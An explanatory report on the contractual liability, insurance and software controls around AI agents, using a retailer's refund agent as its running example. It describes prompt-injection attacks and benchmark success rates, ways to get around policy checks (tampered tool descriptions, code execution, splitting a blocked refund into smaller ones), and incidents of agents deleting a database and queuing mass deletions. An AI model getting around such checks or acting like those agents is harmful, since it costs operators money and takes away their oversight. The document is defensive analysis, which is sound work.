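Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", and is "responsible for all activity under its account". The terms don't use the word "Actions", but a tool call to refund $1,200 would probably count as an output. The retailer or its supplier runs the software that carries out the refund, so from the model developer's point of view, somebody else had a chance to stop it.

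Each side's liability under these terms is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither can claim lost profits, revenue or data from the other. The indemnities are exempt from these limits, but Anthropic's covers only intellectual property claims, so it would not cover a bad refund.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses had a similar cap, with exceptions that included gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". But OpenAI also warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation described a pause for approval before every payment, and a fault made the agent skip it, a customer could have claimed for breach. The warranty did not cover beta services, for which OpenAI accepted no liability, so a business has reason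 to check whether the agent it wants to use is still in beta.

Suppliers of ordinary business software use similar caps. Linear (2026), which makes project-management software, says in a summary of its June 2026 terms that its caps used to protect only the supplier and now protect both parties. They don't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. A mutual cap is fairer because it also limits what the supplier can claim from the customer, but it doesn't raise the amount the customer can recover.

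### How common these terms are

Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the terms of four leading AI companies in April 2026 for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative. The survey asked whether the companies accept the duties of an agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts for another person and owes them duties such as loyalty and care. Greenwood distinguishes four postures:

| Posture | What it means | Where the survey found it |
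| --- | --- | --- |
| Express disclaimer | The supplier denies being the customer's agent or partner | Business terms of OpenAI and xAI |
| Implicit risk allocation | The supplier doesn't deny it, but leaves the risk with the user through disclaimers and caps | Consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Silence or ambiguity | The terms have neither a denial nor strong disclaimers | No strong example |
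| Express acceptance | The supplier accepts defined duties, such as loyalty or care | None of the consumer terms |

Responsibility stayed with customers even when they paid for a better consumer plan. Google capped its liability for Gemini at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever was greater, and xAI capped its liability for Grok at $100 or the amount paid.

The initiative wants suppliers to accept more duties, but Greenwood doesn't accuse them of bad faith. The survey describes their terms as standard commercial risk management and acknowledges that unlimited exposure to agency law might be unworkable for them. But it also finds that companies selling software to law firms often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents, because otherwise the firms' clients could lose legal privilege, the right to keep communications with their lawyers out of court. Suppliers can evidently accept duties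 when customers won't buy without them. This precedent is limited, though, because keeping documents confidential is much easier than guaranteeing that an agent will never pay the wrong person.

A larger study covers more products but in less detail on agents. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, collected terms for 100 products between January and May 2025 and analysed 86 of them. The two law professors left out several enterprise products, including some whose suppliers rely heavily on private contracts, so their figures describe standard online terms:

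| Term | Share of the 86 products |
| --- | --- |
| Excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% |
| Rules out whole categories of damages | 96.5% |
| Lets the supplier alone change the terms | 88.4% |
| Makes the user indemnify the supplier | 87.2% |
| Tries to rule out negligence claims | 84.9% |
| Fixes or caps damages | 83.7% |

Most caps depended at least partly on what the user had paid, but seven products had flat limits, ranging from $50 to $500. More than half the products let one side change the terms without meaningful notice. A customer can therefore set up an agent under one set of terms and discover, after something goes wrong, that different terms apply.

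Continued purchases are weak evidence that customers have accepted this bargain, although a supplier might argue otherwise. Newman and Sawicki cite research in which only 0.2% of a large sample of internet users opened the linked terms. Businesses are more likely to read them, but a buyer who wants a warranty has few alternatives when nearly every supplier excludes it.

Courts in the United States generally enforce limits on damages between businesses, but the law is less settled for ordinary users. The two professors want lawmakers to void some of the most one-sided terms and to consider penalties for companies that combine several of them. Those reforms might help someone with a personal plan, but a retailer should assume that a court will enforce the cap it agreed to.

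### The losses that the terms exclude

Clifford Chance objects that standard contracts exclude the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. Its examples include profits lost on a mispriced product, fines for an automated breach of the rules, customers who leave after an error, and a database deleted by a coding agent. Many contracts treat these as indirect losses or exclude them by name. The supplier then caps its remaining liability at the fees paid.

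Suppose that a group of fraudsters learns how to fool the refund agent, and that it pays them $5,000 a day for 30 days before anyone notices. The retailer has lost $150,000 without the agent once exceeding its daily limit. With fees of $2,000 a month and a 12-month cap, the retailer can recover at most:

> 12 × $2,000 = $24,000
>
> $150,000 − $24,000 = $126,000 left with the retailer

The retailer may well recover less than $24,000. If the supplier provided the agent "as is", the retailer first has to find a promise that the supplier broke. It then has to show that the contract covers this kind of loss. Money paid to fraudsters may count as a direct loss, but the profits lost when honest shoppers go elsewhere probably won't. The cap also depends on fees already paid. If the fraud was discovered after three months, the cap would be $6,000, and the retailer would bear at least $144,000 of the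 loss.

The argument from control justifies making customers responsible for their own choices, but the standard terms also make them responsible for the supplier's. A defender of the terms could reasonably reply that the retailer chose the $5,000 limit and then didn't look at its own payments for a month. That reply doesn't work if the agent loses the same sum by ignoring a limit that the retailer had set correctly. Clifford Chance points out that the supplier largely controls whether an agent acts within the customer's permissions, yet a customer that configured everything properly may still bear the whole loss.

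### Negotiating a higher cap

Clifford Chance advises customers to work out the worst that each agent could do and compare the cost with what they could recover under the contract. Where the contract is large, the customer can ask for a higher liability cap, cover for some of the excluded losses, or the wider indemnities that outsourcing lawyers favor. The firm expects suppliers to offer more over time, as they did when SaaS was new.

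The retailer pays $24,000 a year for the refund agent, so a cap of three years' fees would be $72,000 and would leave it with $78,000 of a $150,000 loss. To cover the whole loss, the cap would have to exceed six years' fees. A supplier is unlikely to agree to that for a contract of this size, and the legal fees for negotiating it could use up much of the benefit.

The retailer may have more success with the company that built the agent than with the company that developed the model. Greenwood notes that the builder can accept duties that the developer refuses. But if the builder paid the developer $1,000 a month for this retailer's share of the model and promised the retailer $150,000, it could recover at most $12,000 from the developer under a 12-month cap. Companies therefore tend to pass the standard terms down the chain to avoid promising more than they could recover.

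### Insuring the loss

Insurance fits well with leaving responsibility with the customer. An insurer can ask each customer what its agent does and charge accordingly, so a dentist wouldn't have to subsidise a bank. It can also spread one retailer's $150,000 loss across many policyholders.

Existing insurance policies divide risk in ways that may not suit agents. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li gives examples from an actuary's point of view. If an agent leaks its login details while using another company's service, the loss falls under cyber insurance. If an agent working for a claims adjuster misreads an inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, the loss falls under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. Li expects agents to affect general liability insurance as well.

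The refund fraud doesn't clearly fall under any of these, because nobody broke into the retailer's systems, no outsider is suing, and the agent had permission to make the payments. Before relying on a policy, the retailer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers money the agent pays out by mistake, including payments that no person approved. Armilla's performance guarantee, which GARP described, is for AI suppliers, so a retailer would benefit from it only through its supplier.

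Li argues that insurers' main difficulty is setting a price, because an agent's behaviour varies and its records are often too thin to show what it did and why. An insurer that can't estimate the risk may charge a high premium, refuse the business or insist on controls. The decision logs that help a customer prove a breach of contract could therefore also help the customer get cover.

### Limiting what the agent can do

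Clifford Chance recommends that customers who can neither negotiate nor insure give the agent less authority. The firm advises them to configure it so that it can't make high-impact decisions, reach sensitive systems or do anything irreversible, and to have a person review important actions. A low liability cap is less of a problem when the possible loss is smaller.

The retailer could cut the agent's daily limit from $5,000 to $800. Thirty days of unnoticed fraud would then cost $24,000, the same as a year's fees. But $800 covers only ten $80 refunds a day, and staff would have to handle the rest. Alternatively, the retailer could keep the $5,000 limit and have someone review the refunds every week. If the reviewer spotted the fraud at the first check, the loss would be at most $35,000, and the agent could still do most of the work.

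## The case for enforcing limits in software

A $5,000 daily limit protects the retailer only if something stops the agent from paying a 26th refund of $200. A contract can't stop a payment, and security engineers don't trust the model to stop itself. They want limits enforced by a *policy check*, which is software outside the model that allows, holds or refuses each tool call after the model chooses it and before it takes effect.

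In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a system in which the model proposes an action and the organisation's own software decides whether to carry it out. They claim that this makes the agent's actions easier for the organisation to control and inspect, but not that it makes the agent safe.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The approach relies on two principles much older than language models. One is least privilege, the narrow permissions that Stoel Rives also recommends. The other is *complete mediation*, which means checking a permission every time a program tries to use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, contrasts complete mediation with giving a program a broad credential at the start and trusting whatever it does afterwards.

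The retailer needs both narrow permissions and a check on each call. A refund agent that can only pay refunds can still pay a thousand bad ones if nothing checks each payment. If software checks every call but the agent can also edit prices and download the customer list, whoever writes the rules has to foresee every misuse of those extra permissions.

Engineers apply least privilege through *API restriction*. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a system accepts from other programs. API restriction limits which APIs an agent can use, and with what permissions and values. The retailer's payment system might accept requests to charge cards, pay refunds and change bank details, but the agent only needs to pay refunds up to a certain amount.

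*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, while *authorisation* decides whether to allow it. The refund agent's login is equally valid whether it requests $80 or $1,200, so authentication alone can't limit the refund. A shopper can't order the payment system to pay a refund, but the agent can, so a shopper who fools the agent gets to use its authority. Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a version of it, which suggests a remedy other than training the model to recognise malicious text. The retailer can set the agent's permissions so that nothing a shopper writes can expand them.

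### One tool call, step by step

Take the shopper whose $80 kettle arrived cracked. The model has looked up the order and now produces the call "refund order 123, $80". In a well-designed system, the call then goes through these steps:

1. The agent's software sends the call to the policy check, together with a credential that belongs to this agent alone.
2. The policy check looks up the credential's *scope*, the range of things its holder may do. This agent may read orders and pay refunds.
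3. It looks for the refund tool on the list of tools that the agent may use for complaints. A call to a tool that isn't on the list fails here.
4. It compares the values in the call with the limits. Order 123 must belong to the shopper who complained, and $80 must not exceed the price paid or bring refunds on the order above $200.
5. It adds $80 to the running total of refunds that the agent has paid without approval in the last 24 hours.
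6. It allows the call, holds it for a person or refuses it. If it allows the call, it passes the request to the payment system using a payment credential that the agent never sees.
7. It records the request, the rules it applied, the result and the name of anyone who gave approval.

The agent never sees the payment credential, because with it the agent could skip the first six steps and contact the payment system directly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a second review of the field, describes several systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and acts for the agent.

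The check also has to judge the final request, because a plan can change. If an employee approves a $400 refund and the agent then asks for $490, the approval should not cover the larger amount. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose turning each approval into a grant that covers one exact action and works once. They tested a small version for money transfers in 100 trials. Each trial included 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. The retailer would want the same protection, because an agent that gets no reply from the payment system may retry the refund and pay the shopper twice.

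Wu and colleagues don't present their software as ready for production. They also caution that an "allow" shows only that the request satisfied the rules given the information supplied, not that the information was true, such as whether the kettle was really cracked.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

Writing "never refund more than $1,000" in the agent's instructions would be easier for the retailer than enforcing the limit in software, but less reliable. The model would probably obey most of the time. However, it reads the instruction as text, like any other input, so a prompt injection may override it, and no other check would then block a mistaken refund. Replit's assistant deleted the database even though it also had instructions.

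Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, measured how much careful wording helps. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the text that the agent reads. With no defence, an agent running on GPT-4.1 did what the attacker wanted in 62.5% of attacked runs. Marking outside text as data cut this only to 53.7%. Repeating the user's request after each tool result cut it to 48.1%, and telling the model to put the user's request first cut it to 41.7%.

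Newer models resist these attacks much better. GPT-5.4 with no defence failed in only 0.2% of attacked runs on AgentDojo. But on DTap, a harder benchmark where an automated attacker generates the attacks, the same model failed in 38.7% of runs, and the three kinds of wording reduced this only to 31–33%. A better model therefore sends fewer bad calls to the policy check, but the retailer still needs the check.

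### Written rules: AgentSpec and Progent

The designs for policy checks differ mainly in where the rules come from. In AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), people write them. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to test and a response. One example rule requires an agent to ask the user to confirm before it transfers money to anyone who is not a verified family member. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or make the model reconsider. For the refund agent, the event would be a refund, the condition an amount above $200 and the response a request for approval.

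Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. For a coding agent, they wrote 25 rules to cover 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online. The rules stopped more than 90% of the unsafe programs. With 12 rules, an agent controlling a robot arm carried out none of the hazardous instructions, though the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the vehicle obeyed the law on every run. Checking the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while the coding agent took about 25 seconds per task and the robot agent about 10.

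These are strong results with almost no delay. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules after reading descriptions of the risks in the test, so they didn't have to predict those risks. They also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules from a few examples. Its rules stopped 87% of the risky code but were sometimes too broad. When told to prevent the robot from pouring liquids dangerously, the model banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a houseplant.

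In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), people write the general rules that apply to every task, and a model writes narrower ones for the task at hand. Each rule allows or forbids the use of a tool depending on the values passed to it, such as "allow a refund if the amount is at most $200". Progent applies the rules that forbid a call first, and it refuses any call that no rule covers.

The model can also propose new rules as the agent learns more, which is risky because an attacker may have written the text that the agent has just read. Progent therefore applies new rules automatically only if every tool call they allow was already allowed under the current rules. Otherwise they need approval. Cutting the refund limit from $200 to $50 would take effect at once, but raising it to $500 for electronics would need approval. A logic program called a solver compares the two sets of rules,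 so an attacker can't change the result with persuasive text.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agent completed about as many tasks as before. These tests assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the rules. When a careful person reviewed the starting rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed a decision.

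Du and colleagues, who built a competing system, got more mixed results from Progent. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, using Progent with GPT-4.1 reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 2.2%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 68.3% to 6.7%. On DTap, the agent completed most of its tasks, but attacks still succeeded 31.1% of the time, against 38.7% with no defence. In DTap's telecom tasks, Progent also made the agent process 2.6 times as many *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write, which suppliers usually charge for. These results deserve some caution because they come from a rival, but they suggest that rules that work well on short, predictable tasks can severely limit an agent whose tasks are open-ended.

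### Rules generated for each task: Sapien

An agent that handles anything a user asks can't rely on one fixed set of rules. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google, describe a personal assistant with a tool for sending money (*Sapien*, 2026). Using the tool is appropriate when the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", but if the user asks for a summary of the inbox, any payment would be theft. A fixed rule would have to allow both payments or block both.

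Sapien therefore writes a new policy for each task before the agent starts. A separate model produces it from the user's request and the tool descriptions, without seeing any emails or web pages that an attacker could have altered. The policy sets the order of the steps and the values the agent may use. In the refund example, the agent must first list the past week's transactions, and may then send money only to someone on that list and only in an amount listed there. A similar policy for the retailer would require the agent to read order 123 before paying, and would limit the refund to the price in the order record. It would block a $180 refund on an $18 item if the record was correct.

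Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on Toolathlon, which has 108 longer ones, using two Gemini and two Claude models. They assumed the worst about the agent. Instead of measuring how often an attack fooled it, they supposed that an attacker already controlled it completely, and asked whether the policy left any route to the attacker's goal. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with Progent's:

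| | A simple list of permitted tools | Sapien |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo attacks blocked (949 attacks, four models) | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon attacks blocked (212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 32% | 65% |

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with a policy than without one. On AgentDojo, they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks, and on Toolathlon the success rate stayed within 4%. The main drawback is that tasks take longer. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing a policy took about two and a half minutes. On AgentDojo's short tasks, average times rose from 12–62 seconds, depending on the model, to 66–144 seconds.

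Most of the attacks that got through depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote. One attacker wanted to change a job candidate's rejection to a "strong hire" in a file that the agent was supposed to write. A rule can check which file the agent writes to, but it can't easily check whether the summary is accurate. Sapien can use another model to check this, but an attacker might manipulate that model too.

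A more basic problem for the retailer is that Sapien and Progent both assume that the person who sets the task is honest, which makes sense for a personal assistant. The refund agent's tasks come from shoppers, some of whom are trying to steal. If the software wrote its policy from a message demanding $900, the fraudster would in effect be setting the limit. The retailer would have to generate the policy from its own instructions and treat the shopper's message as untrusted text. Since it would want much the same policy each time, it might as well write the rules once. Tiffany and colleagues accept that fixed rules suit agents with a single purpose.

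### Limits on running totals: RATION

Rules that apply to each call separately miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Du and colleagues at the AI company Perplexity developed RATION to try to provide such limits.

RATION takes explicit limits from the user's request, such as at most $200 per transfer or three emails in total, and blocks any call that would break one. It also uses records of similar tasks to learn normal behaviour. For each type of task, it counts the tool calls, the calls that change something or contact an outsider, and the tokens used. It then sets a *behavioural threshold* for each count at the 95th percentile, which only about one normal run in twenty exceeds.

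The results were good on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DTap, GPT-5.4 | 38.7% → 16.5% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | 53.7% → 1.4% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 62.5% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB, GPT-4.1 | 46.8% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The largest loss of useful work was on AgentDyn, and it was well within the margin of error. Du and colleagues measured token use, which rose by a third on DTap's telecom tasks. They also switched the controls on one at a time. On AgentDyn, 22.4% of attacks still succeeded with explicit limits on single calls, and adding explicit limits on running totals reduced this to 9.1%.

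RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one test, the user named a web page that didn't exist, and undefended agents often responded by probing other pages the user hadn't mentioned. They did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs. The best competing defence reduced this to 25.0% and RATION reduced it to zero, and the agents still completed every task that had no such error.

The behavioural thresholds are much softer than the explicit limits. When the agent reaches one, RATION holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider, then multiplies the threshold by 1.5 so that it doesn't keep interrupting. After *n* interventions, a threshold that started at *T* has become *T* × 1.5ⁿ. Five interventions give

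> 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6

so a threshold of 20 tool calls would have risen to about 152. An agent that keeps insisting can therefore get a long way past the original figure, and the only thing that RATION asks to reconsider is the model that caused the trouble. This is reasonable for token counts, since a hard task may honestly need more text. It would be a terrible way to limit money. If the retailer treated its $5,000 daily limit as a behavioural threshold, five interventions would raise it to almost $38,000. The retailer should make it an explicit limit, which stays where it is.

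RATION also restarts its count with each task. The fraudster with 25 accounts sends 25 separate complaints, and each looks like a normal task. To enforce a daily limit, the retailer needs a counter that all of the agent's tasks share.

### Rules learned from past behaviour: AgentGuardian

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly all of its rules from records of an agent doing legitimate tasks. The records cover which tools the agent used, in what order and with what values, and the software turns groups of similar values into patterns. For a research agent, it learned to permit reading only text files, with tighter naming rules in one folder, and only between 07:33 and 20:25, because those were the hours in the records. After the learning period, the software treats anything outside the patterns as a violation.

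Abaev and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1 on a research assistant and an IT support agent, after it had learned from 60 legitimate runs of each. It caught 18 of 20 malicious or misleading requests. It also wrongly rejected 8 of 80 legitimate runs (10%), and another 6 failed because the model had invented file names or chosen irrelevant tools. They give no figure for the delay. Because the test included only 20 malicious or misleading requests, the system's long-run miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

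Learning limits from records saves the retailer from writing rules by hand, but it also turns chance events in the records into limits. If the largest refund during the learning period happened to be $160, the agent might be unable to pay $180. If a fraudster was active at the time, the software would treat the fraud as normal. Abaev and colleagues assume that no misuse occurs during this period, and they suggest removing rare or odd cases first. The retailer should probably use the records to suggest limits, which a person can compare with the refund policy before they take effect.

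### The refund limits as rules

The refund agent has one job and clear limits, so written rules fit it best. The software could work down this table and stop at the first line that applies:

| If the request would | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Use a tool that is not on the agent's list | Refuse |
| Bring refunds on the order above $1,000 or above the price paid | Refuse |
| Send money to a card other than the one that paid | Refuse |
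| Bring refunds on the order above $200 | Hold |
| Bring the agent's unapproved refunds in the last 24 hours above $5,000 | Hold |
| Be the third refund in 30 days to the same address or card | Hold |
| Pay a refund that passes every line above | Allow |
| Do anything else that no line covers | Refuse |

A last line for reading orders and sending messages would go above the final refusal, but those calls don't move money.

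Suppose a shopper requests a full refund for a broken $180 coffee grinder. The agent has paid $3,400 in unapproved refunds over the last 24 hours, and this one would raise the total to $3,580. No rule in the software refuses or holds the request, so the money goes out in well under a second. If the total had already been $4,900, the same request would have raised it to $5,080, and the software would have held it.

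The next shopper wants a full refund for a torn $600 sofa. The amount is above $200 but below the $1,000 ceiling, so the software holds the request and sends the details to a person. If that person approves, the software checks the final request again before paying, so the agent can't change the amount to $650 or send the money to another card. If nobody answers, the software doesn't issue the refund.

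A third shopper asks for a $1,200 refund for a television that never arrived. The software blocks the refund, even though the shopper may well be owed the money. The ceiling applies only to the agent, so an employee can still pay the refund through the retailer's ordinary system. The agent should tell the shopper that a person will review the case.

Progent's standard message to a blocked agent includes the advice "Please try other tools or arguments", which helps when an agent has mistyped a file name. But an agent blocked from refunding $1,200 might follow that advice by trying six refunds of $200. The first would go through, but the software would hold the second because it would bring the order's total to $400. A better message would tell the agent to refer the case and stop.

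### What the retailer can use today

The retailer can use existing software to evaluate these rules. Wu and colleagues describe two options, the policy language Cedar and a general-purpose engine called Open Policy Agent. Each takes a structured request and returns a decision, and Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. The cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have established languages for access policies. Shi and colleagues consider such languages unsuited to the changing behaviour of agents, but this matters less for refund limits that stay the same from one complaint to the next.

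The standards for connecting agents to other systems are less complete. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to give agents access to tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. According to Zhou and Zhang, MCP and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which agents use to deal with one another, both standardise authentication but offer only coarse scopes. A scope might let the agent "pay refunds" without limiting the amount, so the retailer would still have to add its own limits.

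The retailer should also ask whether its payment provider can cap refunds on the agent's credential. That cap would still hold if the retailer made a mistake in its own rules.

### Ways around the check

A policy check can refuse only the calls that reach it. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that the programs behind MCP tools frequently run with broad access to their host computer. If the refund agent can run its own code on a machine that stores the payment password, it can pay a refund without making a refund call. Similarly, the real mistake in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of the patching agent was giving the agent write access to far more files than it needed.

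Security engineers would reply that this is an argument for doing the job properly. The agent should have its own narrow credential, the payment password should stay with the intermediary, and the retailer should avoid general-purpose tools. A rule is easy to write for a tool that takes an order number and an amount, but Tiffany and colleagues concede that simple rules can't be used to judge a tool that runs any program the agent writes. In their Toolathlon tests, they removed one such tool from every agent. The reply is convincing for refunds, but less so for a coding agent, which is useful largely because it can run programs.

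A tool call doesn't show all of its effects. "Refund order 123, $80" might cause the order system to cancel a warranty, reorder stock and email the warehouse. Zhou and Zhang point out that a single action can affect several tools and services, and that some effects arrive late, perhaps after someone has withdrawn the approval. They describe systems that check closer to the effect, for example by intercepting the requests that a browser sends or by confining the program that runs a tool. These systems catch more effects, but someone has to work out which low-level requests amount to a refund. A retailer can learn a lot by paying a few test refunds and looking at everything that changes in its systems.

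The check also doesn't cover what the agent writes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for examining only tool calls, which does nothing to stop attacks on the agent's written replies, and Shi and colleagues accept this limit. The refund agent could obey every rule about payments and still write to a shopper, "We will refund your $1,200 today." The retailer could check messages separately, but software is much better at comparing numbers than at recognising a promise.

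Attackers can also target the parts of the system around the check. Du and colleagues tested RATION on DTap's telecom tasks against automated attackers that adapted to it, and the most successful method raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks altered the descriptions the agent reads to learn what each tool does. When the researchers restored the trusted descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%. The retailer should therefore protect its tool descriptions as carefully as its rules.

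### Keeping the rules correct

The strongest practical objection is that someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. It also warns that malicious text could cause an update to loosen the rules. The current version of Progent requires approval for any loosening, which addresses this risk as long as the approver is paying attention. No safeguard of this kind can detect errors in the original rules, so if an employee types a limit of $2,000 instead of $200, the software will enforce the $2,000 limit.

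Having a model write the rules reduces the work but doesn't remove the errors. In one of Sapien's failures, the model misnamed a tool's setting, so its rule limited a setting that didn't exist and left the real one unrestricted. The same thing could happen to the retailer if its payment company renamed "amount" to "refund_amount" in an update. A good design refuses a call when a value it needs to check is missing. That would stop every refund until someone fixed the rule, which is inconvenient but much cheaper than paying refunds without a limit.

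How much work this involves depends on the agent. Wang and colleagues needed 25 rules for the coding agent's 25 types of risk, and they expect to add rules as new risks appear. The refund agent needs fewer than ten, and most change only when the retailer changes its refund policy. One employee could be responsible for the rules and send the $180, $600 and $1,200 requests through a test copy of the system after every update. If the $1,200 refund goes through in the test, the retailer can fix the rule before a shopper finds the gap.

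## The case for real-time monitoring and escalation to people

Supporters of real-time monitoring expect any set of rules to have gaps, because people write rules only for problems they have thought of. A retailer might have a rule against large refunds but none about 25 new accounts that each report a damaged $200 order on the same morning, so its software would pay every claim. Supporters want someone to watch what the agent is doing and have the power to stop it.

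IMDA recommends continuous monitoring partly because organisations can't anticipate every risk before an agent starts work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use agents, similarly argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" rather than approving every action.

### Approval, live monitoring and later review

A person can judge an agent's actions before, during or after its work. *Prior approval* requires the agent to wait until a person agrees to an action. *Live monitoring* lets the agent act without asking, while software and people watch for signs of trouble and can interrupt it. *Later review* means that a person reads the records once the work is done.

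Suppose the retailer rarely pays more than three refunds of $190 to $200 in an hour, and sets an alert to trigger at the eighth. If the fraudster's claims arrive together, live monitoring would stop the agent after it had paid $1,600, saving the other $3,400. A review the next morning would reveal the same pattern, but only after the agent had paid all $5,000. Requiring approval for refunds above the $200 limit wouldn't help, because every claim is within it. Even if staff had to approve every refund, they would see the claims one at a time and might miss the fraud.

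Prior approval works better than monitoring for a single serious action. An employee who sees a doubtful $900 claim can refuse it, whereas an alert might arrive after the payment. But prior approval also makes honest shoppers wait.

Later review is the cheapest arrangement and suits reversible actions. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, divided up the requests to its own IT agent. The agent handles about 60% of them alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos can rely on later review for password resets because they are reversible. The retailer has less room to do so because it can rarely recover a refund paid to a fraudster.

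### From the alert to the restart

An alert is useful only if people know what to do next. For the 25 false claims, a full escalation procedure might run as follows:

1. Monitoring software detects a *signal*, here the eighth refund just under $200 in an hour. Other signals might be an attempt to open a system without permission or a long run of identical tool calls.
2. The software assigns a *severity tier*. IMDA suggests leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review, halting the agent for serious ones, and shutting it down in a catastrophe. A badly worded apology belongs in the lowest tier, and the run of refunds in the middle one.
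3. The software pauses the agent before anyone has looked at the case, because an agent can pay many refunds while a person is still opening the file. The pause can be narrow, so that the agent still answers questions about deliveries but can't pay anyone.
4. The alert goes to a named person with the authority to decide, or to a named deputy. With a shared inbox, everyone can assume that somebody else is dealing with it.
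5. That person sees all eight refunds together, with the photographs, the age of each account and the total paid. IMDA advises keeping requests short and making the risk clear, instead of sending long logs.
6. A time limit starts to run. The retailer might allow 15 minutes for this alert but four working hours for a single $400 refund.
7. If nobody answers in time, a default applies. IMDA recommends refusing the action when supervisors are unreachable, and also when the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers.
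8. The named person decides whether to restart the agent, and on what terms. After this fraud, the retailer might require approval for any refund to an account less than a week old.
9. The retailer notifies the supplier and sends it the logs and the model version. The supplier may be able to correct a fault or warn other customers about the same fraud.

Refusal is a sensible default for refunds, because a shopper who waits another day usually loses little. The same default could be disastrous for an agent that blocks network intruders, because an intruder benefits from every minute of inaction. The customer therefore has to choose a default for each kind of action.

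The retailer also needs to think about how to present the information in step 5. In another of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language so that engineers know what they are approving. This helps, but a model can also produce a persuasive justification for a bad action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that approves or blocks the actions of the coding agent Claude Code in place of a person. Anthropic removed the agent's own messages from the text this software reads, so that they couldn't lead it to a bad decision. The retailer could similarly show its employees the order and the photograph before the agent's summary.

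### What it takes to stop an agent

A suspension right permits the retailer to stop the agent, but somebody still has to know how. Closing the agent's session may end only the exchange with the model. Refunds that have already reached the payment system will still go out.

The retailer first needs to revoke the agent's credentials. This is much easier if the agent has its own login, because cancelling one shared with staff would lock them out too. Some access tokens keep working until they expire, so the retailer should also set its policy check to refuse every call from the agent. If the agent has started other agents, the retailer has to stop those as well.

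Queued work comes next, such as scheduled emails, automatic retries and payments waiting for an overnight run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running together) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic's software flagged the commands before they ran. If an engineer had only closed the session after the deletions were queued, the deletions might still have run.

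Completed steps are the hardest to deal with. The retailer can restore an altered record from a backup and may be able to cancel a refund that the bank hasn't processed, but it can't unsend an email. It helps to list beforehand how to undo each tool's effects and how long that remains possible. For a refund, the list might include reinstating a warranty that the order system cancelled automatically.

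Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. If it cancels an order for a kettle and halts before issuing the refund, the shopper has neither the kettle nor the money. Staff then have to finish or reverse each incomplete job while answering new complaints. IMDA warns that employees may lose the skills to do this work by hand once agents take it over. The retailer could check whether its staff still have those skills by switching the agent off for an hour on a quiet afternoon.

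### How many alerts people can handle

Suppose a much larger retailer has an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are out of bounds. Its monitoring software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990:

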